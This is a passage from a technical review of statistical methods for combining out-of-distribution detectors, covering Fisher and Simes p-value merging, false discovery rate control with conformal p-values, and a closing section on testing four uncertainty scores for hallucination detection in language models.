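These results support combining detectors more strongly than they support any particular rule for combining them. MaxCos is the best detector for textures, at 98.4%, but reaches only 69.6% on the collection closest to ImageNet's classes, where another detector reaches 78.2%. Using the best detector for each collection would give an average of 90.3%. Fisher's method comes within half a point of that and doesn't require knowing which collection an image comes from.

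Fisher's method doesn't always beat the best single detector. On a large vision transformer (ViT-L-16), the Mahalanobis distance alone averages 96.8% and Fisher's method 96.1%. But on ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance is the worst of the fourteen detectors, at 69.6%. A user who relied on it alone would lose 27 points by switching from ViT-L-16 to ResNet-50, so the 0.7 points lost by combining can be seen as a reasonable trade for protection against such a drop.

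The rules differ more when judging small groups of images. Dadalto and colleagues compared the fused scores in each group with those of 1,000 ordinary images, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distribution functions. For groups of three, with cartoons, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes as the shifted images, the AUROC was 94.3% for Fisher's method, 92.5% for the mean of quantiles and 82.0% for the smallest p-value.

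### Choosing which detectors to combine

In a search over every possible subset of the fourteen detectors, the best set of four reached an average AUROC of 91.4%, 1.6 points higher than all fourteen together. That gain is about three times the advantage of Fisher's method over averaging. The 91.4% is optimistic, because the four were selected from 1,001 possible sets of four using labelled outliers from the test collections.

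The best subset would have been hard to guess because it includes a gradient-based detector that ranks second to last on its own. The best four detectors for the collection closest to ImageNet's classes are all different from the best four for the most distant collection. When no outliers are available to guide the choice, using all the detectors is a reasonable default, since larger subsets did better on average and in the worst case.

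Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) made selection the centre of their method in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*. They started with 28 detectors, searched for good sets of up to four, and compared four ways of combining them:

- The majority vote is the rule that Magesh and colleagues called "naive averaging", here with every detector's threshold set at the same false-rejection rate.
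- The empirical distribution rule counts the calibration images that score no higher than the new image on every detector at once, and rejects the image if their share is large.
- The copula rule replaces this count with a smooth formula. It fits a standard distribution to each score, and a function called a copula describes how the scores depend on each other.
- Centre-outward quantiles match the calibration images' score vectors to points on nested spheres at the lowest total cost. The rule rejects an image whose scores lie outside the region matched to the inner spheres.

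The second and third rules favor rejecting images that several detectors score as unusual. With two independent detectors and a false-rejection rate of 5%, the empirical distribution rule rejects an image only if the product of its two quantiles exceeds about 0.70. An image that scores above every calibration image on one detector is therefore rejected only if it also scores above about 70% of them on the other. Bonferroni would reject it based on the first detector alone. Requiring agreement is less risky when the search has already removed detectors that miss the problem.

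The experiment used half of the bad images to select the detectors and the other half for testing, so no test images were used in the selection, although both halves came from the same collections.

The best single detectors have an average AUROC of 88.0% over the six benchmarks. With detectors chosen by the same search procedure, the majority vote averages 89.2%, the empirical distribution rule 89.6%, centre-outward quantiles 89.7% and the copula rule just under 90%. The rules again differ by less than a point. Most of the gains come from clearly out-of-distribution images. On the images closest to CIFAR-10, no combination gains more than 0.4 points, and some lose up to 0.5.

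Novello and colleagues found that using more than four detectors did not improve results and sometimes made them worse. This is compatible with the ImageNet result, because adding a detector protects a set chosen blindly but does little for one that was already well chosen. They also used substitute outliers from unrelated collections to select detectors, and many of the resulting sets offered better trade-offs between near and distant outliers than any single detector.

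### Merging and averaging in other studies

Xue, He and colleagues (2022) combined several networks instead of several scores in *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models*. They computed the nearest-neighbour distance in each of seven networks for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, then merged the p-values with Simes' method. On CIFAR-10, the combination missed 3.8% of bad images at a false-rejection rate of about 5%, compared with 11.0% for the best single network. On ImageNet, it missed 28.1%, compared with 36.5%. The ImageNet figures are somewhat optimistic because, for four of the five networks, the researchers chose the number of neighbours that gave the fewest missed images.

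They also tried three simpler rules: rejecting an image if any network does, if the average p-value is below the limit, or if more than half of the networks reject it. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Rule | CIFAR-10: good images rejected | Bad images missed | AUROC | ImageNet: good images rejected | Bad images missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any network | 30.1 | 1.0 | 98.8 | 11.5 | 17.4 | 93.5 |
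| Average p-value | 0.0 | 27.9 | 100.0 | 2.6 | 44.1 | 93.2 |
| Majority vote | 0.4 | 4.8 | 99.9 | 6.4 | 26.8 | 93.5 |
| Simes | 5.0 | 3.8 | 99.1 | 5.1 | 28.1 | 94.0 |

The shares of missed bad images are not directly comparable, because the rules reject different shares of good images. On CIFAR-10, Simes rejects fourteen times as many good images as the majority vote, but its share of missed bad images is only one percentage point lower. The vote would probably be the better test if it were loosened until it also rejected 5% of good images. The average p-value misses many bad images only because its threshold is far too strict, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 is the highest of the four. On ImageNet, however, Simes has an AUROC 0.8 points higher than the average p-value.

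The CIFAR-10 gains may be hard to repeat, because any method of combining networks helps much more when their errors are nearly independent. Seven independent tests at 5% would together reject 30.2% of good images, almost exactly the 30.1% observed on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because the networks all process the same photographs, and an odd photograph should get unusual scores from several of them. On ImageNet, five independent tests at 5% would reject 22.6%, twice the observed share, so those networks' errors clearly overlap.

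Li and colleagues' layer-wise detector also gained unevenly from combining scores. With nearest-neighbour distances on CIFAR-100, merging the layers with Fisher's method cut the share of missed images from 67.8% to 34.8%. But with softmax confidence, energy and a related score, computed at the exits of another network trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced that share by only 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points. The best rule also depended on the performance measure. With nearest-neighbour distances on CIFAR-10, Fisher's method missed the fewest images, but the Cauchy combination had a higher AUROC (97.8% compared with 96.9%). Li and colleagues did not test a plain average of the layers.

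In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) worked with generative models, which learn the distribution of images instead of assigning labels. These models give each image a likelihood, but a low likelihood is a poor indicator that an image is out of distribution. The models they trained on pictures of clothing usually gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

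They therefore used two other statistics. The typicality statistic measures how far an image's log-likelihood is above or below the average for training images. The score statistic uses the gradient of the log-likelihood to measure how strongly the image would change the model's parameters. They combined the two p-values with Fisher's method and compared the result with an existing approach that fits a smooth density to each statistic and adds the log-densities.

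Fisher's method had a higher AUROC than a fitted density in eight of ten comparisons on two pairs of clearly different datasets. Its average advantage was 0.7 points on clothing against digits and 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. One likely reason is that only high values indicate an outlier, and Fisher's method flags only those, while a fitted density also flags unusually low ones. Merging can lower the AUROC when one statistic is useless. For one model, typicality was slightly worse than guessing, and adding it to the score statistic lowered the AUROC from 91.1% to 86.0%.

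### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the fused scores, so it cannot show whether a test keeps its false-rejection rate at the stated level. Dadalto and colleagues note that Brown's correction, like any increasing transformation, leaves AUROC unchanged, and they report Fisher's method with and without the correction in a single row. In the example with correlations of 0.5, the uncorrected test would reject about 21% of good images and the corrected test about 5%, although both would have an AUROC of 89.8%.

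Checking the false-alarm rate requires fixing the threshold in advance and counting how many fresh good images are rejected. The paper tabulates no such count, though it would have been easy to make with the 50,000 suitable images available. It does plot the corrected statistics on good images, and these resemble the theoretical distributions, but a good overall fit is weak evidence about the most extreme 5%. Novello and colleagues likewise give their main results as AUROCs.

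Xue and colleagues report the realised rate. On CIFAR-10, it was between 4.9% and 5.1% at a nominal 5% for all four types of score they tested. On ImageNet, they set the nominal rate to 6.5% to bring the realised rate close to 5%, so the Simes test was conservative there, as one would expect with overlapping networks. This measured rate is more convincing than their proof, which assumes independent scores and wrongly ignores the order of the sorted p-values when integrating over them. For two p-values and a limit of 5%, their formula gives an acceptance probability of 2 × 0.975 × 0.95 = 1.85, which is impossible. Their conclusion still holds because the Simes test is exact for independent p-values.

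Li and colleagues state only that their detectors accept approximately 95% of good images, and one of their results casts doubt on this. For Simes with nearest-neighbour distances, CIFAR-10 as the good images and textures as the bad ones, they report that the detector accepts 20.7% of bad images and has an AUROC of 65.3%. If it accepts 95% of good images, it accepts a random good image and rejects a random bad one with probability 0.95 × 0.793, or 75%. Whenever this happens, the bad image has the more suspicious score, so the AUROC must be at least 75%. Either the reported AUROC is wrong, or the detector accepted at most about 82% of good images. The figures for Fisher's method contain no such contradiction, but Li and colleagues could have settled the question for both methods by reporting the measured percentage of good images accepted.

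Bergamin and colleagues used Fisher's threshold for independent p-values, and supported this choice by showing that their two statistics have a correlation of −0.014. But uncorrelated statistics can still be dependent. In their own Gaussian example, the D pixel values of a good image are independent standard Gaussians. If Q is the sum of their squares, the score statistic is Q and the typicality statistic is |Q − D|/2. The score statistic therefore determines the typicality statistic, yet for large D the two are almost uncorrelated, because Q is about equally likely to be above or below D. In this example, a nominal 5% Fisher test would reject about 7% of good images.

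For one real model, they also plotted Fisher's statistic on good images, and it closely followed the expected chi-squared distribution. This is better evidence than the correlation. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to whole test sets. With models trained on clothing, the share of good images rejected stayed below the nominal level. With models trained on CIFAR-10, they could control errors only above a certain level, which they attribute to the lower AUROC. But a weak detector with valid p-values would still keep errors within the limit; it would just find few bad images. The lack of +1 terms in the p-value formula may have contributed, because they also estimated p-values by a plain count, here among 3,000 validation images. A good image that exceeds all 3,000 on either statistic then gets a p-value of zero, and the procedure rejects it at any level.

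## Screening many inputs with one calibration set

Bergamin and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to whole test sets, which is a different problem from merging several scores of one image. Suppose the bank collects 1,000 messages overnight and decides in the morning which ones its staff should read. Each message has a single score and a single p-value. The bank computes all the p-values from the same calibration set, so they depend on each other even if the messages are independent. This dependence has a known form, whereas the bank does not know how strong the dependence is between several scores for one message. Bates and colleagues worked out how the shared calibration set affects the usual tests.

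### Two meanings of 5%

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 messages are bad. If the bank flags every message with a p-value of at most 0.05, it can expect to flag 5% of the 980 good ones, or 49. If it also catches 18 of the bad ones, 49 of its 67 flags, or 73%, are false. The false-rejection rate is 5%, as intended, but the staff spend most of their review time on good messages.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false flags among all flags, with the share counted as zero when nothing is flagged. To keep it at or below α for m messages, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ αk/m, and flags the k messages with the smallest p-values. At most mt good messages are expected to have p-values of t or less. If k messages in total do, the estimated share of false flags is mt/k, and the procedure flags as many messages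 as it can while keeping this estimate at or below α.

For 1,000 messages and α = 0.05, the bank can flag k messages only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.00005k. With 999 calibration messages, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the bank must flag at least 20 messages or none. With 9,999 calibration messages, two messages that outscored the whole calibration set would be enough for it to flag something. Suppose the bank has 9,999 and its smallest p-values are 0.0001 (eight times), 0.0002 (twice), 0.0004, 0.0006 and 0.0009, with the rest far above their thresholds. The twelfth is exactly at its threshold of 0.0006 and the thirteenth is above its threshold of 0.00065, so the bank flags twelve messages. About 0.6 good messages should have p-values of 0.0006 or less, which is 5% of the twelve flagged.

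If eleven of the twelve flagged messages are bad, the bank answers the other nine bad messages, whereas it answers only two under the fixed threshold. Which error rate to control therefore depends on how burdensome a flag is. In Bates and colleagues' example of suspicious financial transactions, someone has to review each flag and perhaps contact the customer. If abstaining causes little trouble, 49 unnecessary abstentions may be acceptable in exchange for answering seven fewer bad messages.

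### Fisher's method across messages

The bank might first ask whether the batch contains any bad messages. Fisher's method, applied to the p-values of all m messages, seems suitable because the messages are independent.

This test rejects too often because the p-values are correlated. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two good messages have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration inputs. The correlation stays the same after any non-constant transformation of the p-values, such as taking logarithms. With 999 calibration messages it is only about 0.001, but a batch of 1,000 has almost half a million pairs, and their combined correlations nearly double the variance of Fisher's statistic. In general, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + γ, where γ = m/n is the ratio of test inputs to calibration inputs.

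The cause is chance variation in the calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new message looks slightly too suspicious. In a large batch, the random differences between messages average out, but this shared error does not.

As m and n grow in a fixed ratio, the false-rejection rate of a nominal 5% test approaches the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 1.645/√(1 + γ). Bates and colleagues also derive the distribution of the rate across calibration sets, and the last column below shows its 90th percentile.

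| Test inputs per calibration input (γ) | Average false-rejection rate | Exceeded by one calibration set in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 35.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 71.7% |

These are large-sample limits, and they are the same for every score with a continuous distribution. Because the dependence is known, Fisher's test can be corrected for it. For 1,000 messages and about as many calibration messages, the threshold for Fisher's statistic rises from 2,105 to 2,149. Bates and colleagues supported the correction with simulations that used 100,000 calibration inputs and ratios from 1/8 to 8. For large batches, the correction agrees with Brown's scaled chi-squared distribution.

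### Why Benjamini–Hochberg still works

The same dependence does not harm the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because what matters there is its direction. The argument has four steps.

1. If the procedure flags R messages, each false flag adds 1/R to the share of false flags. The false discovery rate is therefore the sum of the average contributions of the good messages.
2. A good message can be on a list of length r only if its p-value is at most αr/m, which has probability at most αr/m. If the list always had length r, the message's average contribution would be at most αr/m × 1/r = α/m.
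3. The length of the list varies, however. The bound could fail if lists tended to be short whenever a good message had a small p-value, because each false flag would then count for more. Positive dependence prevents this. When one good message has a small p-value, the others tend to be small too, so the list tends to be longer.
4. Each good message therefore contributes at most α/m. For the bank, 980 × 0.05/1,000 gives a false discovery rate of at most 4.9%.

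The precise condition in step 3 is positive regression dependence on a subset, which means that a larger p-value for one good message never makes the p-values less likely to be jointly large.

A small example shows why a shared calibration set has this effect. Suppose three calibration messages and one good new message have the scores 10, 20, 30 and 40, in some order. By exchangeability, the new message is equally likely to have any of them. If it has 40, its p-value is 1/4 and the calibration scores are 10, 20 and 30, so another message with a score of 35 also gets a p-value of 1/4. If the good message has 10 instead, its p-value is 1 and the calibration scores are 20, 30 and 40, so the other message's p-value rises to 1/2. A lower score for the good message leaves higher scores in the calibration set, which tends to raise the p-values of all the other messages.

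Bates and colleagues prove the general result for good inputs that are independent of each other and of the calibration data, with ties broken at random. The bad inputs may depend on each other, as they would if many customers asked about the same new product.

With a bound of 4.9%, the procedure is slightly stricter than necessary, and it would be much stricter than necessary if half of the messages were bad. Storey's correction estimates the share of good messages from the number of large p-values and raises α accordingly. If 250 of 1,000 p-values exceed 0.5, about 500 messages are probably good, so the procedure can run at nearly 10%. The correction can fail when p-values are positively dependent, but Bates and colleagues prove that it is valid for conformal p-values.

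### Guarantees for the calibration set actually drawn

The false discovery rate in these results is still an average over calibration sets. The adjusted p-values from the first section remove this limitation. By the Beta law, the share of good messages with a p-value of at most i/(n + 1) behaves like the i-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. The method chooses limits b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest uniform number is at most bᵢ for every i at once. It then replaces the p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

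The limits should be tightest for small i, because only small p-values lead to flags. A standard bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, adds the same amount to every p-value. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 0.1, it adds 0.039, which makes flags almost impossible. The version based on the Simes inequality sets b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n), which gives the 0.0046 from the first section. A third version uses simulation to find limits that are as low as the Simes limits for the smallest p-values and lower for moderate ones.

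Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of independent messages are independent. The bank can therefore use the adjusted p-values in any test that requires independence, including Fisher's. The result is valid for at least 90% of calibration sets if δ = 0.1.

The Simes version can greatly reduce the number of flags. In the bank's batch of 1,000, it flags no messages instead of twelve. It raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.0001 to 0.00046, so at least ten messages would have to outscore all 9,999 calibration messages before that p-value could lead to a flag, and only eight do. It raises the next p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0006, which would require at least twelve messages with original p-values of 0.0002 or less, but there are only ten. The remaining p-values also miss their thresholds.

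Bates and colleagues compared ordinary p-values with the simulation-based adjustment on real data, using an isolation forest, a detector that flags inputs that random splits easily separate from the rest. One input in ten was an outlier, and they used Storey's correction with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The table gives the results as percentages, and its first two columns show the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate over repeated splits of the data.

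| Data | False discovery rate, ordinary | False discovery rate, adjusted | Power, ordinary | Power, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8 | 19.8 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0 | 16.8 | 75.4 | 68.4 |
| Credit card | 22.8 | 20.2 | 67.9 | 61.1 |
| Digits | 26.6 | 17.3 | 41.7 | 9.6 |
| Mammography | 28.6 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 5.9 |

The adjustment reduces power very little when the detector finds nearly all the outliers, because the procedure's threshold is then relatively high and the adjustment changes moderate p-values little. It reduces power most when the detector finds few outliers. Averaged over the splits, ordinary p-values kept the false discovery rate below 20% or very close to it on all data sets, so a user who screens many separate data sets may not need the adjustment.

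Testing groups instead of single inputs can recover some of the lost power. Bates and colleagues also merged the p-values of ten inputs at a time with Fisher's method and applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the groups. With adjusted p-values and a target of 10%, they detected 81% of the groups with outliers on the digits data. The bank would know only that a group contains a bad message, not which one. In simulations where half the inputs in a bad group were outliers, Simes and the harmonic mean detected no bad groups, since both methods need a few extremely small p-values and the calibration set was too small to produce them.

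### Merging within messages, testing across them

The bank can now combine both levels. It has three scores for each of 1,000 messages and wants to limit the false discovery rate. The order of the steps affects how much it can prove.

Merging the scores before calibrating is the safest order. If the fusion function is fixed in advance, the fused score can be treated as a single score, so the result of Bates and colleagues applies directly. With 9,999 calibration messages, two new messages that outscore all of them can be enough for a flag.

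The other order is to compute three p-values per message, merge them with Bonferroni and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the merged values. Each merged p-value is valid on its own, but the proof of positive dependence assumes each message is ranked on a single score, so it doesn't cover the smallest of three ranks. The bank could allow for any dependence by dividing the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5. Because the smallest merged p-value is 0.0003, the procedure would then flag either no messages or at least 45.

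The bank could also use adjusted p-values. If it adjusts each score's p-values with δ/3, all three adjustments hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Given the calibration set, the merged values of different messages are then independent, so Benjamini–Hochberg is valid. But the smallest merged p-value would be about 0.002, so the procedure would have to flag at least 41 messages to flag any. With only 20 bad messages, neither method is useful here.

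If the fusion step needs ranks, the bank can apply the pooled ranking described earlier to all 10,999 messages. This meets the condition for Marandon and colleagues' guarantee on the false discovery rate. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

### Learned scores and known bad examples

Their method, AdaDetect, learns the score from the batch with the two-group classifier described earlier, then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the resulting conformal p-values. The bank could train the classifier on its three scores to find the best way to combine them. With only 20 bad messages among thousands, the classifier would have little to learn from, so the method is more promising when bad messages are common.

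The guarantee limits the expected share of flags that are false, but the share in a particular batch can exceed that limit. Gazin and colleagues bound the share in the batch itself, for all thresholds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Their bound also applies to AdaDetect.

The bank may also have bad messages from earlier months. In *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) use such examples without assuming that future bad messages will resemble them. They compute two preliminary p-values for each message. The first, p₀, measures how unusual the message is compared with good messages, and the second, p₁, compared with known bad ones. They divide p₀ by p₁ and calibrate the ratio on good messages.

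Suppose two messages both have p₀ = 0.04. One looks like a typical bad message, with p₁ = 0.50, so its ratio p₀/p₁ is 0.08. The other looks unlike both the good messages and the known bad ones, with p₁ = 0.02 and a ratio of 2. If 14 of 999 good calibration messages have ratios of 0.08 or less, the first message's final p-value is 0.015. The second message's p-value will be much larger. Misleading examples of bad messages could reduce detection power, but the false-rejection rate would still stay within its limit.

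The same approach can choose between detectors by picking the one that best separates the known bad examples from a pool of the good calibration messages and the new message. The order of the pool does not affect the choice, so the p-value remains valid. Trying several detectors and keeping the one that flags the most messages is not valid, and Liang and colleagues report that it severely inflates the error rate. In their image experiments, the integrative p-values often had almost as much power as the best detector chosen with hindsight, and sometimes more.

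These guarantees hold for one message at a time. In a batch, each message has its own pool and so a slightly different score function, and the proof of positive dependence no longer applies. Benjamini–Hochberg still controlled the false discovery rate in Liang and colleagues' experiments. Because that control is unproven, they also offer a more complicated procedure with a proven guarantee. It sets a separate threshold for each message and must sometimes drop flags at random. *AutoMS* also selects among detectors, but without labelled outliers. It searches for the detector that flags the most inputs while controlling the false discovery rate.

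### The random split

Any method that divides good messages at random into training and calibration sets could flag different messages with a different split. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) considers resampling schemes as alternatives to a single split.

E-values let the bank average over splits. The e-value form of Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest k for which at least k messages have e-values of m/(αk) or more, then flags the k messages with the largest e-values. If it flags R messages, each false flag adds 1/R to the share of false flags, and 1/R is at most α/m times that message's e-value. The e-value of a good message has an expected value of at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most α. This holds under any dependence, even if each e-value is an average over many splits.

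For example, the bank could decide in advance to give a message an e-value of 1/0.0006 ≈ 1,667 if its p-value is at most 0.0006, and zero otherwise. If twelve messages met this cutoff, that would be just enough to flag all twelve. But if each met it in only nine of ten splits, their average e-values would be 1,500, and the bank would need at least 14 such messages to flag them. Averaging makes the list more stable but favours messages that meet the cutoff in nearly every split. The fixed cutoff is also a weakness, because the best value depends on the number of bad messages in the batch.

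### Finite samples in benchmarks

A published benchmark has the same problem as the bank, because researchers estimate a detector's false-rejection rate on a finite set of good images, and the estimate may be too low by chance. Novello and colleagues applied the adjustment of Bates and colleagues to benchmark results. They replaced the estimated rate at every threshold with an upper bound that holds for all thresholds at once with 99% confidence, then recomputed the AUROC.

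The correction lowered the AUROC by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points for 18 detectors tested with a ResNet18 network on OpenOOD, a standard collection of image benchmarks. For CIFAR-100 and similar-looking bad images, the best detector fell from 81.0% to 79.6%. The top five were within 0.7 points of each other before the correction, so the uncertainty in each figure is larger than the differences between them. The corrections were larger and varied more on ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection data sets that are often much smaller.

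The ranking of detectors is still meaningful. All of them were tested on the same images, so an unusually easy set of good images would tend to make them all look better, and the correction was similar for most. A direct test of the difference between two detectors would be more informative than comparing their corrected scores. The correction also does not account for sampling error in detection power, which comes from the bad images.

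## Four uncertainty scores for detecting hallucinations in language models

In the image benchmarks, an image is good if it comes from the right collection. There is no such boundary for a language model that answers questions, because it may get one ordinary question right and the next one wrong. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) adapt the image-classifier test of Magesh and colleagues to detect hallucinations, which they define as answers that sound confident but are wrong or nonsensical. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who merged the layers of an image classifier.) Their test merges four scores that other researchers had already proposed.

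### Which prompts count as good

The null hypothesis is that the model is unlikely to hallucinate on a given prompt. This resembles the correctness null from the first section, but it concerns the prompt instead of one particular answer. To label a prompt, Li and colleagues sample 20 answers from the model and compare each with a reference answer. They call the prompt good if at least 18 answers are acceptable, and they include only good prompts in the calibration set.

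An answer is acceptable if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is above 0.3. ROUGE-L measures the word overlap between two texts. Its usual formula is 2L/(a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the texts in words and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both, with or without gaps. Suppose the bank uses a language model to answer questions about its history, and one reference answer is "12 March 1907". The wrong answer "12 March 1909" shares two words with the reference, so it scores 4/6 = 0.67 and passes. If the reference is just "1907", the correct answer "Our first branch opened in 1907" scores 2/7 = 0.29 and fails.

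The 18-of-20 rule makes detection easier for scores that measure disagreement. If ten sampled answers are right and ten are wrong, the answers conflict and the rule labels the prompt bad, so abstaining always counts as a detection. But a customer receives only one answer, and if the label depended on that answer alone, about half of these abstentions would count as false rejections.

### Four measures of disagreement

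Suppose the bank's model gives 1907 as the year in 12 of its 20 answers, 1909 in five and 1912 in three. The four scores summarise this disagreement in different ways.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, groups answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "1907" and "It opened in 1907" form one group. The score is −Σ P(C) log P(C), summed over the groups C, where P(C) is the probability that the model's answer falls in that group. Estimating these probabilities by counting gives a score of 0.94 here. The score would be 0.39 if the groups had 18, 1 and 1 answers, and zero if all 20 agreed.

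Alpha semantic entropy replaces the strict grouping with a random one, inspired by the distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process. In that process, each item either joins another, with a probability that depends on how close the two are, or starts its own group. The "alpha" is a parameter of the grouping, fixed at 0.5 in the experiments, and is unrelated to the limit α on false rejections.

The spectral eigenvalue score does not sort the answers into groups. It treats them as points in a network and uses the similarity of each pair as the strength of the link between them. The score is the sum of max(0, 1 − λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix built from these links. If the answers form groups that are identical inside and completely different from one another, the score equals the number of groups. It would be 3 for the bank's example and also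 for groups of 18, one and one. Partial similarity gives fractional values. For example, two answers with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.33 groups.

Lexical similarity adds up the ROUGE-L scores of all pairs of answers. Its sign has to be reversed so that larger values are more suspicious. The score is sensitive to wording. For example, "1907" and "It opened in 1907" mean the same but have a ROUGE-L of only 0.4.

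All four scores compare the same 20 answers with one another and do not check whether they are true. If the model wrongly answers "1909" every time, every score takes the value that least suggests a hallucination, so no rule for merging the scores could detect the error. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out outside sources of knowledge and methods in which another language model judges the answers. The test also requires generating 20 answers to every new prompt before deciding whether to give one.

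### Protection against the wrong score

The main experiments used four models on CoQA, a collection of conversational questions about a passage of text, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The table gives detection power in per cent at a false-rejection rate of 10%, averaged over ten random draws of 1,000 calibration prompts.

| Questions and model | Spectral eigenvalue | Semantic entropy | Alpha semantic entropy | Lexical similarity | Merged |
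|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Llama-2-13B | 68.07 | 56.70 | 71.33 | 66.17 | 70.95 |
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 61.10 | 51.54 | 56.32 | 39.96 | 57.21 |
| CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.08 | 50.51 | 65.82 | 68.34 | 65.07 |
| CoQA, DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 65.39 | 54.50 | 69.22 | 72.78 | 68.34 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-2-13B | 85.26 | 80.77 | 85.41 | 29.61 | 86.47 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 84.82 | 75.86 | 77.76 | 45.03 | 81.69 |
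| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.90 | 80.82 | 86.57 | 57.30 | 87.95 |
| TriviaQA, DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 89.45 | 86.60 | 90.39 | 45.18 | 90.88 |

The merged test is best in three of the eight rows, by at most 1.4 points. In the other five, it trails the best single score by up to 4.4 points. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, it detects 87.95% of bad prompts, compared with 57.30% to 86.57% for the single scores. On CoQA with Mistral-7B, it detects 57.21%, compared with 61.10% for the spectral score.

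The merged test is useful because it protects against choosing the wrong score. Lexical similarity is the best score on CoQA for two models but the worst on TriviaQA for all four. Someone who chose it after testing DeepSeek-v2-Lite on CoQA would detect only 45% of bad prompts on TriviaQA, half as many as with the merged test. But someone who always used the spectral score or alpha semantic entropy would do almost as well as with the merged test. Averaged over the eight rows, each of these scores detects 75.4% of bad prompts, compared with 76.1% for the merged test.

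The merged test compares better on AUROC, where it leads in six rows. For DeepSeek-v2-Lite on CoQA, its AUROC is 91.3%, compared with 90.4% for lexical similarity, but lexical similarity's detection rate is 4.4 points higher at a 10% false-rejection rate.

The two measures differ far more on arithmetic word problems, where Li and colleagues tested two smaller models. Lexical similarity has an AUROC of about 85% on SVAMP, a collection of simple problems, but detects 0% of bad prompts at a 10% false-rejection rate. This is probably because many prompts have tied scores. Li and colleagues kept only the final number from each answer and computed the score on the distinct numbers, so one different number can make the answers look completely dissimilar. A prompt can have up to two wrong answers in 20 and still be labelled good, and more than 10% of good prompts may have at least one. If these prompts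 all tie at the most suspicious score, any threshold that rejects a prompt also rejects more than 10% of good prompts.

Including this useless score lowers the merged test's detection rate only slightly on SVAMP, where that test detects 93% of bad prompts. The spectral score alone detects 96% to 97%, and it also does better than the merged test on GSM8K, a harder collection. In one GSM8K test, however, only 27 good prompts were left for measuring the false-rejection rate, so the measured rate could change only in steps of about 3.7 percentage points, such as from 7.4% to 11.1%.

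Li and colleagues compared the merged test only with the single scores, not with an average of the four ranks or a learned combination, either of which might have offered the same protection. The six models all date from 2023 or 2024, and no replication on newer ones seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) also treats hallucination detection as a hypothesis test, but it uses one signal, comparing the sequence of entropies in a single answer with a reference distribution.

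### A threshold tuned to 10%

The theorem for the image classifier also applies to prompts, with four scores instead of eleven. For α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the test should abstain if one p-value is at most 0.006, two are at most 0.012, three are at most 0.018, or all four are at most 0.024. If the four scores were independent, or copies of one another, this test would abstain on 2.4% of good prompts.

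In the experiments, Li and colleagues instead chose empirically the coefficient that multiplies the thresholds, so that the false-rejection rate came out at 10%. With independent or identical scores, that coefficient would have to be about 0.1, compared with 0.024 in the test with the guarantee. The power in the table is therefore the power of a much more permissive test.

As in the image experiments, matched rates cannot show whether a threshold set in advance would reject good prompts at the intended rate. Suppose a fault in the calibration set made every p-value half as large as it should be. The tuned coefficient would also be halved, and the table would be the same. But a bank that fixed its threshold in advance would reject about twice as many good prompts as it intended.

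The calibration set is also too small for the theorem, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. With 1,000 prompts, the share of good prompts below the lowest threshold follows a Beta(6, 995) distribution and exceeds twice its mean with probability 0.020. The condition requires this probability to be at most δ/16, so δ must be at least 0.32, and the guarantee holds with at most 68% confidence. Under the published condition, 90% confidence would take about 1,670 prompts. Adding up the actual probabilities instead, as for the image classifier, gives about 91% confidence with the original 1,000.

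Further experiments used 2,000 and 5,000 calibration prompts, enough to satisfy the condition at ε = 1, and again measured power at a matched rate of 10%. With 5,000 prompts, power on CoQA rises by 1.2 to 3.5 points. On TriviaQA, it barely changes for three models and falls by 1.6 points for Mistral-7B.

The researchers could have tested a preset threshold without new data. After drawing 1,000 calibration prompts, they had at least 1,500 good prompts left for each model and collection, enough to measure a rate near 10% with a standard error below 0.8 percentage points.

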